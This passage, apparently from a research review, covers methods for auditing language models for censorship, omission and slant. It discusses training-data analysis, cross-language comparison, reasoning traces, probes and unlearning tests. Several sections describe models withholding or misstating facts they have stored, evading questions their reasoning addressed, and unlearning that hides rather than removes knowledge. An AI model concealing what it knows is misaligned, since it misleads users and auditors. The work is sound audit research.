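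Even two versions of the same model can refuse different topics. Perplexity, an American company, had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political refusals. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing power, still refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered. Perplexity was using the compressed version in its paid service for developers, and fixed the problem by April 2025. Until then, an audit of the full-precision version would have missed the refusals those customers were getting.

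## Audits of what answers omit or slant

A chatbot asked about Thiaroye might give the official toll of 35 dead without mentioning that the army's account is disputed. To identify that omission, an auditor needs a list of what a good answer would contain, and writing such lists for thousands of questions is slow. Auditors have therefore mostly compared answers from different models, or from the same model in different languages. Both methods can miss information that all the answers omit.

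### When most models agree

Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures. Another model recorded whether each description linked the person to any item on three lists: serious international crimes, human rights, and the United Nations' development goals. The team had no independent record of what each description should mention, so it compared the models with one another. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description accused someone of a war crime, the team counted an omission against any model that did not.

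Suppose all 14 models describe the invented Velmar shooting. Since 80% of 14 is 11.2, at least 12 models have to mention a point before its absence counts against the rest:

| Point | Models that mention it | Omissions counted |
|---|---|---|
| The police shot strikers | 13 | 1 |
| The strikers said they were unarmed | 11 | 0 |
| The union held its own inquiry | 0 | 0 |

If every corpus lacked the union's inquiry, every model would get a perfect score on that point. The second row also illustrates a problem with the method, which can catch one model that differs from the rest but may miss several that leave out the same thing. Three of the 14 models came from Chinese companies. If those three left out a point that the other 11 mentioned, only 79% of the models would have mentioned it, and the method would count no omissions. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but also count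 more ordinary differences in emphasis.

Noels and colleagues found fewer clear patterns in omissions than in refusals. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often omitted points about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look open. However, only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had a crime that 80% of the models mentioned in English, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan, Russia's YandexGPT and Anthropic's Claude all had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers, and the researchers did not adjust for length. They also warned that their mostly Western panel might exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

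The team studied only people with Wikipedia articles in all six official UN languages. This makes a lack of training text a less likely explanation for the omissions, but it also means the study provides little evidence about obscure people and events.

### Asking a model what is missing

An auditor with thousands of answers will probably want a model to check them. Language models have been much better at noticing what someone added to a text than what someone removed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. For example, a model given 117, 121, 125, 129 and then 117, 125, 129 should answer 121. The best model averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, a measure that falls when a model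 overlooks a missing line or lists one that is still there.

When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. They suspected that removed lines were harder to detect because attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text, has no token to attend to in a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average.

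The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current ones can do. Untidy text can make missing lines harder to find. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.2, documents with stray spaces inside words, which scanning software sometimes produces. For three families of models, accuracy was lowest when spaces filled a moderate share of the gaps between letters, and partly recovered when they filled nearly all of them. An auditor comparing scanned testimonies should therefore clean up the spacing first.

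An audit of contested history is harder than any of these tests, because nobody has a complete original to compare with the chatbot's answer. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case, in which a model checked a written note against the doctor-patient conversation it described. The note could be worded differently from the conversation and still be complete. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the judging model scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, the figure was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

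Asking the judge to look for omissions, or asking it eight times, did not make it reliable. Listing the facts in the conversation first and then checking the note for each one helped more, but one version of this method still caught only 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Most of the judges ran without extended reasoning, and the lead author works for a company that sells such evaluations, so other teams should repeat the test. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing messages missed most omissions and most other errors, at about the same rate.

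These results suggest that historical audits should use specific questions. For example, an auditor should ask the judge whether an answer about Velmar gives the death toll or mentions the union's inquiry, rather than whether it leaves anything out. People should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

The list needs to be drawn up carefully, because two leading models barely agreed on which medical facts were important until the researchers gave them written criteria. The researchers also checked 98 notes that came with public collections of medical conversations, and every note had a significant discrepancy with its conversation. An encyclopedia article on Velmar may be similarly unreliable as a reference, and an auditor who treats it as complete would miss anything that both the article and the model's answer left out.

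### State-scripted news in the training data

A model can also answer every question on such a list and still favour one side. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether governments cause this kind of slant in foreign models that they don't regulate. Five of the paper's six studies are mainly about China.

In the first study, researchers looked for state-scripted text in training data. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that promotes Xi Jinping's political thought. They called both "state-coordinated media". They then looked for copies in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, the multilingual web corpus.

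To detect copying, the researchers compared every run of five words in two documents. If a web page and a scripted article each contain 400 different runs and share 80 of them, their similarity is 80/400 = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

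Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares copies from anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

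The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training data, so for the second study the team tested whether their models had memorised state-coordinated text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of 1,000 20-word phrases typical of such text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, and did at least as well on these as on phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models trained on the phrases, but it doesn't show which websites the phrases came from, since foreign newspapers also quote scripted articles.

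### From training text to answers

Finding a text in a corpus does not show that it affected the model's answers. So for their third study, Waight and colleagues experimented on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had trained on very little Chinese. They further pretrained copies of the model, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each copy the same post-training in English. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had no extra pretraining.

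After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed its answer to say that China was a democracy, but training on the same number of ordinary web pages did not.

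The comparison between kinds of text is the paper's best evidence that scripted news in particular can slant a model. The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is less certain, because the team added the scripted news at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence. Llama 2 had also learned little from other Chinese text that might have balanced it.

For the fourth study, the team asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, expecting the Chinese answers to draw more on Chinese training text. The team translated GPT-3.5's two answers to each of 70 questions about China into the same language, and nine research assistants compared them without knowing which was originally in Chinese. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was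 52.8%, close to chance.

The team then used models as judges for a larger set of questions, with these results for China:

| Model | Chinese-language answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger model showed the bigger difference. Answers in Chinese were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not consistently more favourable to Britain or the United States.

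The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from records of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers' own wording is therefore less likely to have produced the result.

The sixth study covered 37 other countries, from Turkmenistan and Vietnam to Norway and Haiti. The team chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, so that the country's own media would probably supply much of the text about its politics. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with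 the most press freedom, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or less so. The pattern remained when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages.

The models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues used the newest models at the time of publication to replicate the tests of memorised phrases, of Chinese against English, and of the 37 countries.

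### More praise or less criticism?

Together, the six studies provide strong evidence that state-controlled media can slant a foreign model's answers, but much weaker evidence that models omit things because censors removed critical text.

The match rate measures how much state-coordinated text a corpus contains, but not how much critical text it lacks. Two corpora could each have 1,000 documents that mention the same leader, 240 of them copied from state media. Both would have a match rate of 24%, even if 300 of the remaining documents in one corpus criticised the leader and none did in the other.

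The comparisons of answers have the same weakness. The judges chose which of two answers reflected better on a country, but an answer may do so because it adds praise or because it leaves out an atrocity. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that a judging model may be better at detecting added praise than omissions. To distinguish between them, an auditor could list favourable and critical facts in advance and count how many of each appear in the answers.

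In the Llama 2 experiment, the researchers added text but did not remove any. A direct test of omission would be to train one model on a Chinese corpus, train another on the same corpus without the critical accounts of an event, and ask both about that event. None of the six studies did this. Their questions were also about leaders, institutions and political systems, so the results don't show how well the models describe particular past events.

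Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, some benign. For example, people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without state pressure. They argue that state influence best explains the six results together. Their argument is persuasive for slant, because the Llama 2 experiment separated scripted news from other Chinese text. The 37-country study is harder to interpret, because countries with little press freedom may differ from the others in many ways that affect what people write online.

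### The same question in two scripts

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, give an example that looks much more like omission. They asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. When they asked in simplified Chinese characters, it described the Uyghurs' language, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. It described surveillance, mass detention camps and accusations of genocide when they asked in traditional characters.

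People in mainland China mostly use simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. A question can keep the same words and grammar in both scripts, which avoids many of the differences that arise in translating between Chinese and English. One study used this to test seven American models between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers asked each model about 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and 500 political prisoners, and about 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. They asked each question ten times.

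They measured differences between the scripts in four ways: how often the model refused, how opinionated its answers were, which adjectives they associated with each subject, and how closely they resembled censored text. For the last measure, they trained a classifier on Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia. It correctly classified 91% of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

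Ahmed and colleagues found evidence of what they call censorship bias in every model, but the detailed results are mixed. Seven models and four measures gave 28 tests for questions in Chinese. The sensitive subjects produced evidence of bias in 17 tests, and the ordinary nouns produced a significant difference in 8. Only 11 tests showed a difference for the sensitive subjects but not for the ordinary nouns. Censorship could plausibly explain those 11, but the results for ordinary nouns show that the two scripts also differ for other reasons.

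Most of the models, however, refused more often in traditional characters than in simplified ones, and the researchers counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias. The classifier labelled almost none of Claude's answers in simplified characters as censored, but a substantial share of those in traditional characters. If the classifier measured censorship correctly, this is the opposite of what the researchers expected.

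Ahmed and colleagues also asked the questions in English and told the models to answer in one of the two Chinese scripts. They report that this reduced the bias in most models without removing it. The number of tests with evidence of bias fell only from 17 to 15, and the ordinary nouns now produced differences in 10. The language of the answer seems to matter as well as the language of the question. A user who reads English might do better to request the answer in English too, but this experiment didn't test that.

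To find a possible source, the researchers searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. So censored websites are a routine part of the crawl, but a single page would be enough for a site to count. The search didn't measure how much of the crawl came from these sites or identify what their censors had removed.

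### Censored or thinly documented?

Studies of other languages suggest these differences aren't unique to Chinese. Ahmed and colleagues describe an audit by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, who asked three chatbots about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. When asked in Russian, Google's chatbot followed Russian information controls more closely than the others and tended to give false information about Vladimir Putin's opponents. Waight and colleagues also cite earlier research, including a study of territorial disputes, that found models may answer the same question inconsistently in different languages.

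Answers can also differ between languages without censorship. Some languages have little text online, and some communities have had little written about them in any language. Ahmed and colleagues mention BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge covering 16 countries or regions and 13 languages. Models did better on cultures with more material online. A model might therefore describe a protest badly in a small language only because little has been written in that language.

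Scarce training text may lead a model to give wrong or vague information rather than omit it. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared three models' answers in Bengali and English, using a list of the information that each task required. The researchers recorded separately whether each item was missing, wrong or too vague to be useful. The models did not omit critical information more often in Bengali, but two open-weight models clearly covered less of the required information adequately, which a count of omissions alone would not have shown. The tasks were not about contested history, but an auditor of historical answers should use the same categories, because a model with little training text about Velmar might give the wrong year or mention only "unrest at the port".

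An auditor can help separate censorship from scarcity by asking about uncontested events from the same place and period, such as a flood or the opening of a railway. Suppose Velmar has its own language. The table shows roughly what to expect from answers in that language if the model learns little about Velmar from other languages:

| Cause | Flood and railway | Date and place of the shooting | Union's account |
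|---|---|---|---|
| Little text of any kind exists in the language | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Censors removed everything about the shooting | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Censors left only the police account | Good | Good | Poor |
| The developer trained the model to avoid the shooting | Good | Poor | Poor |

If the model answers well about the flood and the railway, its silence about the shooting probably isn't caused by a general shortage of text. But the second and fourth rows are identical, so this test can't distinguish censorship of the web from a restriction that the developer added. It also can't show that a censor was responsible. Local newspapers may have covered the flood for weeks and ignored the shooting because the victims were poor migrants. The auditor should therefore choose comparison events that received about as much attention outside the country as the shooting did.

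Waight and colleagues' 37-country study could be extended to test whether a scarcity of text explains favourable answers about the government. Its languages include Icelandic and Estonian, which have few speakers. If answers are more favourable in equally small languages from countries with less press freedom, scarcity alone is a poor explanation. But the study excludes languages that many countries share, such as French, English, Spanish and Arabic, so it can't test how a model's account of Thiaroye differs between French and other languages. Ahmed and colleagues suggest comparing regional varieties of Arabic, since the countries where they are spoken have different censorship rules. That might work for events that several Arab states describe differently, if the model can write each variety well.

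### When knowledge passes between languages

Models don't keep what they learn from each language separate, which makes comparing languages harder. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that models may use English as an internal link between languages.

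This complicates Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of scripts. If censored text in simplified characters also influences answers in traditional characters, the difference between the two sets of answers would understate the effect of that text. English answers are probably less influenced by it, but comparisons with them bring back the problems of translation and cultural difference.

Suppose a chatbot with its web search switched off accurately describes the union's inquiry into the Velmar shooting in English but omits it in the local language. Its training text must have included information about the inquiry in some language, so the omission can't be due to a complete lack of such information. Other possible causes include too little text in the local language, local text that repeats the police account, and post-training that differs between languages. The auditor could ask the chatbot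 to translate its own English answer. If it refuses or leaves the inquiry out, a restriction on the subject becomes more likely, because translating the answer requires no knowledge of the event.

Full answers in both languages reveal less about the training data, because the model may have learned everything from English text even if censors had removed every mention of the inquiry from the local-language web. Users would benefit, but the auditor would miss the gap. If the answers omit the inquiry in every language, the comparison shows no difference, just as comparing several models reveals no omission when they all have the same gap. The inquiry could be missing from the whole corpus, or a restriction could block it in all languages.

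Developers could also remove the difference between answers in different languages without correcting the slant. Waight and colleagues note that a company might translate questions behind the scenes or train a model to answer consistently across languages. A chatbot that translated every question into English would give Chinese users the answers English users get, including any errors and omissions. An auditor would then need other evidence to find the slant.

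A difference between two answers doesn't show which is more accurate. English text has omissions of its own, and a more critical answer is not always more complete. To find what each answer omits about Thiaroye, an auditor could ask in French, English and Wolof and check every answer against the same list: the official toll, the historians' higher estimates, the dispute over whether the men were armed, and the records that are missing or still closed.

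## Signs that a model holds knowledge it does not state

If a chatbot doesn't mention the union's inquiry into the Velmar shooting in any language, it may have learned nothing about the inquiry, or it may know about it but not say so. As with repeated questions, one reliable sign that it knows about the inquiry rules out the first explanation, but finding no sign leaves both open.

A sign that a model holds unstated knowledge is sound only if it couldn't be explained by something else, such as the wording of the question, a web search, a lucky guess or the auditor's own measuring tool. It is also evidence only about the fact tested, since a model that has information about an event's death toll may have none about the inquiry.

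A search for signs can easily fail because results can depend heavily on the prompt. The reign-name test found later text in the corpus of Liu's first model. The character that revealed it ranked first after one prompt, but fifth and 77th after two others. An auditor who had tried only the last of these prompts would probably have missed the later text.

### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services let users read it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. They added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

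For each topic, they counted how many of its words appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer:

relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning)

If the topic were "Velmar dock shooting", and the reasoning used all three words but the answer used only "dock", the score would be 33. DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank for 12 topics. Another 72 topics scored zero, meaning that none of the topic words in the reasoning appeared in the answer. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison topics.

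This is good evidence that the model is evading the question, but poor evidence that it knows the answer, because the question already contained the topic words. A model can repeat the name of a protest without having learned anything about it.

Qiu and colleagues also gave each reasoning text to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared its answer with R1's. On topics about specific events, V3 used words that R1 didn't, including "fact" (58 times) and "transparency" (52 times). But some of the differences may come from V3's own information and habits. The words missing from R1's answers also included "comment", "suggestion" and "improve", which V3 might use if it were reviewing the reasoning instead of answering the original question.

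The method revealed least about history. Only 19 topics were historical, and about a quarter of them triggered censorship, yet R1's answers on the historical topics stayed fairly close to V3's. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a filter, biased training data or both may already have led the reasoning away from the question.

An auditor could get stronger evidence by checking the model's reasoning for facts that are in neither the question nor the answer. Suppose someone asks what happened at Thiaroye in 1944, with web search off. If the reasoning mentions the soldiers' demand for back pay and the answer doesn't, the model had that information and left it out.

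### Ninety questions for censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that sometimes state a fact and sometimes deny it. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics that Chinese models often censor, including the Great Leap Forward and Liu Xiaobo. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B each question five times and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, 10 for tuning their methods and 90 for testing them. They scored refusals as halfway between true and false, so the selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over those it always refused.

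The researchers scored the answers against a list of more than 1,500 facts, which they drew from the answers of an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, one fact was that he had helped to draft Charter 08, a call for democratic freedoms. The test left out any fact that GPT-4.1-mini never mentioned.

In ordinary use, Qwen3-32B stated 45% of the facts in an average answer, and 37% of its answers contradicted at least one fact. The researchers then tried to make it more honest by changing its instructions, the text before the question or its internal activity, or by briefly training it on unrelated examples of honesty. The strongest methods that needed no access to the weights also worked on three larger Chinese models. The table shows what the models stated over ten answers to each question. A fact counts as stated if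 a model's answers gave it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

| Model | Stated, ordinary use | Stated, best prompting method | Never mentioned, ordinary use | Never mentioned, best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 86% | 9% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 92% | 49% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 92% | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 81% | 28% | 12% |

An auditor who asked DeepSeek-R1 each question ten times in the ordinary way would have missed about half the facts, and might have concluded that its corpus lacked them. Nearly all the missing facts appeared under another method. Casademunt and colleagues argue that the models must have stored these facts already, because none of the methods supplied information about the sensitive topics.

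The researchers' argument is convincing for specific details such as Charter 08. It is weaker for general claims, such as that police detained protesters, which a model could guess once a prompt encouraged it to criticise the government. An auditor should apply the same methods to invented events and see how often the model makes similar claims. The remaining 4% to 12% of facts could be missing from the corpus or still hidden. The researchers also asked for well-known aspects of each topic, so the results may not hold for an obscure massacre.

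The researchers also tested lie detection. When they showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better, with 90% and 6%. Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained errors was less reliable. A smaller Qwen3 model reported errors in 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. The researchers excluded answers that were hard to classify, so real audits would probably be less accurate.

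If a model flags its own account of Velmar as false, it may have information that contradicts the account. But it may also be reacting to a propagandistic tone, and a flag doesn't show what happened.

### What a probe measures

An auditor with the weights can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on them. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

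P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Real probes use thousands of activations, but suppose one uses only two, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of 0. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which gives a probability of 75%.

The auditor needs examples labelled true or false to set the probe's weights. If these include "the police shot strikers at Velmar in 1952", labelled true, and the same sentence with the year changed to 1961, labelled false, the probe can learn the right year from the labels. It would then pass a test on Velmar even if the model had no information about the shooting.

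Casademunt and colleagues avoided this by training their probes on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to the censored topics. Each pair contained the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. On Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 86% of untruthful answers but also 43% of truthful ones, so it was much less useful than asking the model. On the smaller model, it flagged 69% of untruthful answers and 3% of truthful ones.

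### Answers that never appear in a thousand attempts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to measure how much more information a model holds than its outputs reveal. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

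Suppose the auditor has the right name for the leader of the Velmar strike and four wrong ones. If the model's token probabilities rank the right name above two of the wrong ones, external knowledge is 2/4 = 0.5. If a probe ranks it above all four, internal knowledge is 1. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge if no score based on token probabilities does as well as the probe. They also require that the probe was not trained on the fact being tested.

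"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three open-weight models on about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A probe trained on each model's internal states was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the best method based on the model's outputs. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

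A model's failure to give the right answer in 1,000 attempts is weak evidence that the fact was missing from its training data. A model that gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 90% chance of never giving it in 1,000. The auditor also needs many plausible wrong answers to compare with the right one. With only nine, a probe that scored answers at random would rank the right one first 10% of the time.

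Nobody had an obvious reason to censor facts about record labels or book authors, so hidden knowledge can come from ordinary difficulty in recalling a fact. Finding it doesn't show that a developer suppressed anything. The method also can't reveal a fact the auditor hasn't thought of, because the auditor has to supply the right answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

An auditor can check whether a model recognises a name without having the right answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate signals, some corresponding to recognisable ideas. They used the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

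In Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One responded to LeBron James, and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown. The unknown-name signals were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then tested whether changing the signals affected the answers. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal in the smallest Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name signal instead, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The unknown-name signal seems to work partly by reducing how much later parts of the model use the name when retrieving facts.

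Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. Signals for declining to answer are active by default, and signals for familiar names suppress them. The model gives the sport Michael Jordan played but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. The model named a famous paper when asked for one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but Karpathy didn't write it.

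If a chatbot denies any knowledge of Thiaroye but a strong known-name signal appears when it reads the word, the denial would be suspicious. Yet the model might recognise Thiaroye only as a suburb of Dakar, so the auditor would need to test phrases specific to the killings. A missing signal would prove little, because Ferrando and colleagues defined "unknown" by what a model could recall, and a name that appeared on three pages of the corpus could easily count as unknown. It is also unclear whether training a model to avoid a subject would change the signal.

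### Estimating how often a term occurred

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often a term appeared in the pretraining corpus, which is what an auditor looking for omissions most wants to know.

Their method starts with a relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model should continue with "trumpet". Let *s* be the activations for the name at a middle layer, and *o* the activations just before the answer at the last layer. The model gets from *s* to *o* through many complicated steps. Merullo and colleagues tested whether one simple formula could replace them for every musician:

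*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

The matrix *W* records how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The constant *b* is the average remainder, and β is a scaling factor chosen for each relation. They judged the formula mainly by two measures:

- **Faithfulness** is how often the formula predicts the same next word as the model.
- **Causality** is how often the formula can be used to change the model's answer, for example by editing the activations for Miles Davis so that the model says "guitar".

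They applied this to about two dozen relations in two versions of OLMo and an older model, GPT-J, all of which have public training data. The formula worked better for relations whose paired terms, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appeared together more often in training (a correlation of 0.82 in OLMo). Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't matter whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

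The team then worked in reverse, training a statistical model to estimate a term's frequency from these measures, together with the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. They tested the statistical model on relations it hadn't been trained on. About 70% of its estimates for single terms were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was 2.1 on a natural log scale, or a factor of roughly eight. When it used only accuracy and probabilities, which can be measured without access to the language model's weights, the error was 4.2, or a factor of about 67.

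The method also worked to some extent on a model whose corpus it had not used. When the team trained it on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency, compared with 42% for estimates based only on accuracy and probabilities, and 31% for always guessing the average frequency. When they trained it on GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%.

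### Could it flag a rare event?

Some individual errors were very large. The method estimated that the constellation Boötes, a fairly rare term, appeared 974,550 times in GPT-J's corpus, which is 346 times the true count of 2,817. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. An auditor who saw only the estimate of 131 would have wrongly concluded that a very common name was rare.

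In the earlier example, a corpus has 30 documents on Velmar and 3,000 on a similar shooting in Saint-Aubry. Even if the two events were equally common, the estimate for Velmar would be at least 100 times lower than the one for Saint-Aubry about 11% of the time. This assumes that the method applies to such events and that its errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average size of 2.1. A hundredfold difference would therefore be a reason to investigate but not proof of a gap, and smaller differences would be very little evidence of one.

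Averaging over many names would help. An auditor could compare 50 colonial camps with 50 similar places elsewhere, though errors within one relation may all be in the same direction and so not average out.

The method also has problems that averaging can't solve. The auditor would need to know how often "Velmar" appeared together with the shooting, but its estimates for pairs of terms were barely better than guessing the average. Merullo and colleagues also left out terms and pairs that occurred fewer than twice, so they never tested whether the method could recognise a term or pair that was completely absent.

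A poor fit doesn't prove that a model is ignorant either. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo had a causality score of 44% for matching stars to their constellations, yet it named the correct constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average.

### Real and invented events

The classical Chinese model described earlier had an average perplexity 2.39 times as high on invented events as on real ones. Chen and colleagues call this difference internal knowledge, but they calculated it from token probabilities, so an auditor could measure it without the model's weights if the developer provides those probabilities.

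The test also covered seven English and Japanese models. All four English models separated real from invented events, and the ratio rose from 1.70 in the smallest to 2.51 in the largest. The two smallest Japanese models showed no reliable difference, and real events had the higher average perplexity. An auditor who used this test on a weak model could mistake that weakness for a gap in its training data.

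A third group of prompts mixed real people and events with invented actions, such as a famous poet passing an imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying. These had the highest perplexity, 4.24 times that of real events. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned which people and actions belong together. But flying would be surprising in almost any court record, whatever the model had learned about the poet. To test for knowledge of Velmar, an auditor should compare the model's perplexity on the real shooting with its perplexity on equally plausible alternatives, such as the same event in a different year.

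### What access to the weights adds

An auditor with access to the weights can find information that a model almost never states and make much more precise estimates of frequency. If the developer has released both the base model and the finished assistant, the auditor can also compare them. Suppose a probe trained on uncontested facts scores "the men at Thiaroye were unarmed" higher in the base model and "the men at Thiaroye were armed" higher in the assistant. Post-training would then be a likely cause of the change. If "armed" scored higher in both, one-sided coverage would be a more plausible explanation. None of these studies tried this on a contested event, and a probe's score wouldn't show which account is true.

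Inspecting a model's weights still can't show which document it learned a fact from, or prove that the corpus contained nothing about an event. If a probe finds no trace of the union's inquiry, the corpus may have lacked it, the model may have failed to learn it from a few pages, or the probe may have missed it. Outside auditors also can't run these internal tests on the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, because their weights are secret.

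## Experiments in restoring missing and withheld knowledge

An auditor who has a model's weights can also retrain the model and see what changes. Retraining may correct an omission and can help show what caused it. If a model begins to describe the union's inquiry into the Velmar shooting after training that never mentioned the inquiry, the model had probably stored that information already.

### Teaching some facts to bring back others

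Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test based on this idea. They wanted to know whether machine unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model or only hides it. The test works as follows:

1. Collect facts on a subject that are independent, so that nobody could work out one from the others.
2. Split them at random into a training set and a held-out set.
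3. Train the silent model on the training set only.
4. Question it about the held-out set.

If the held-out answers return, the model must have stored them, because the training didn't supply them.

In one experiment, the facts were the years of major twentieth-century events. Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and asked multiple-choice questions about another 157. For comparison, they gave the original model the same retraining:

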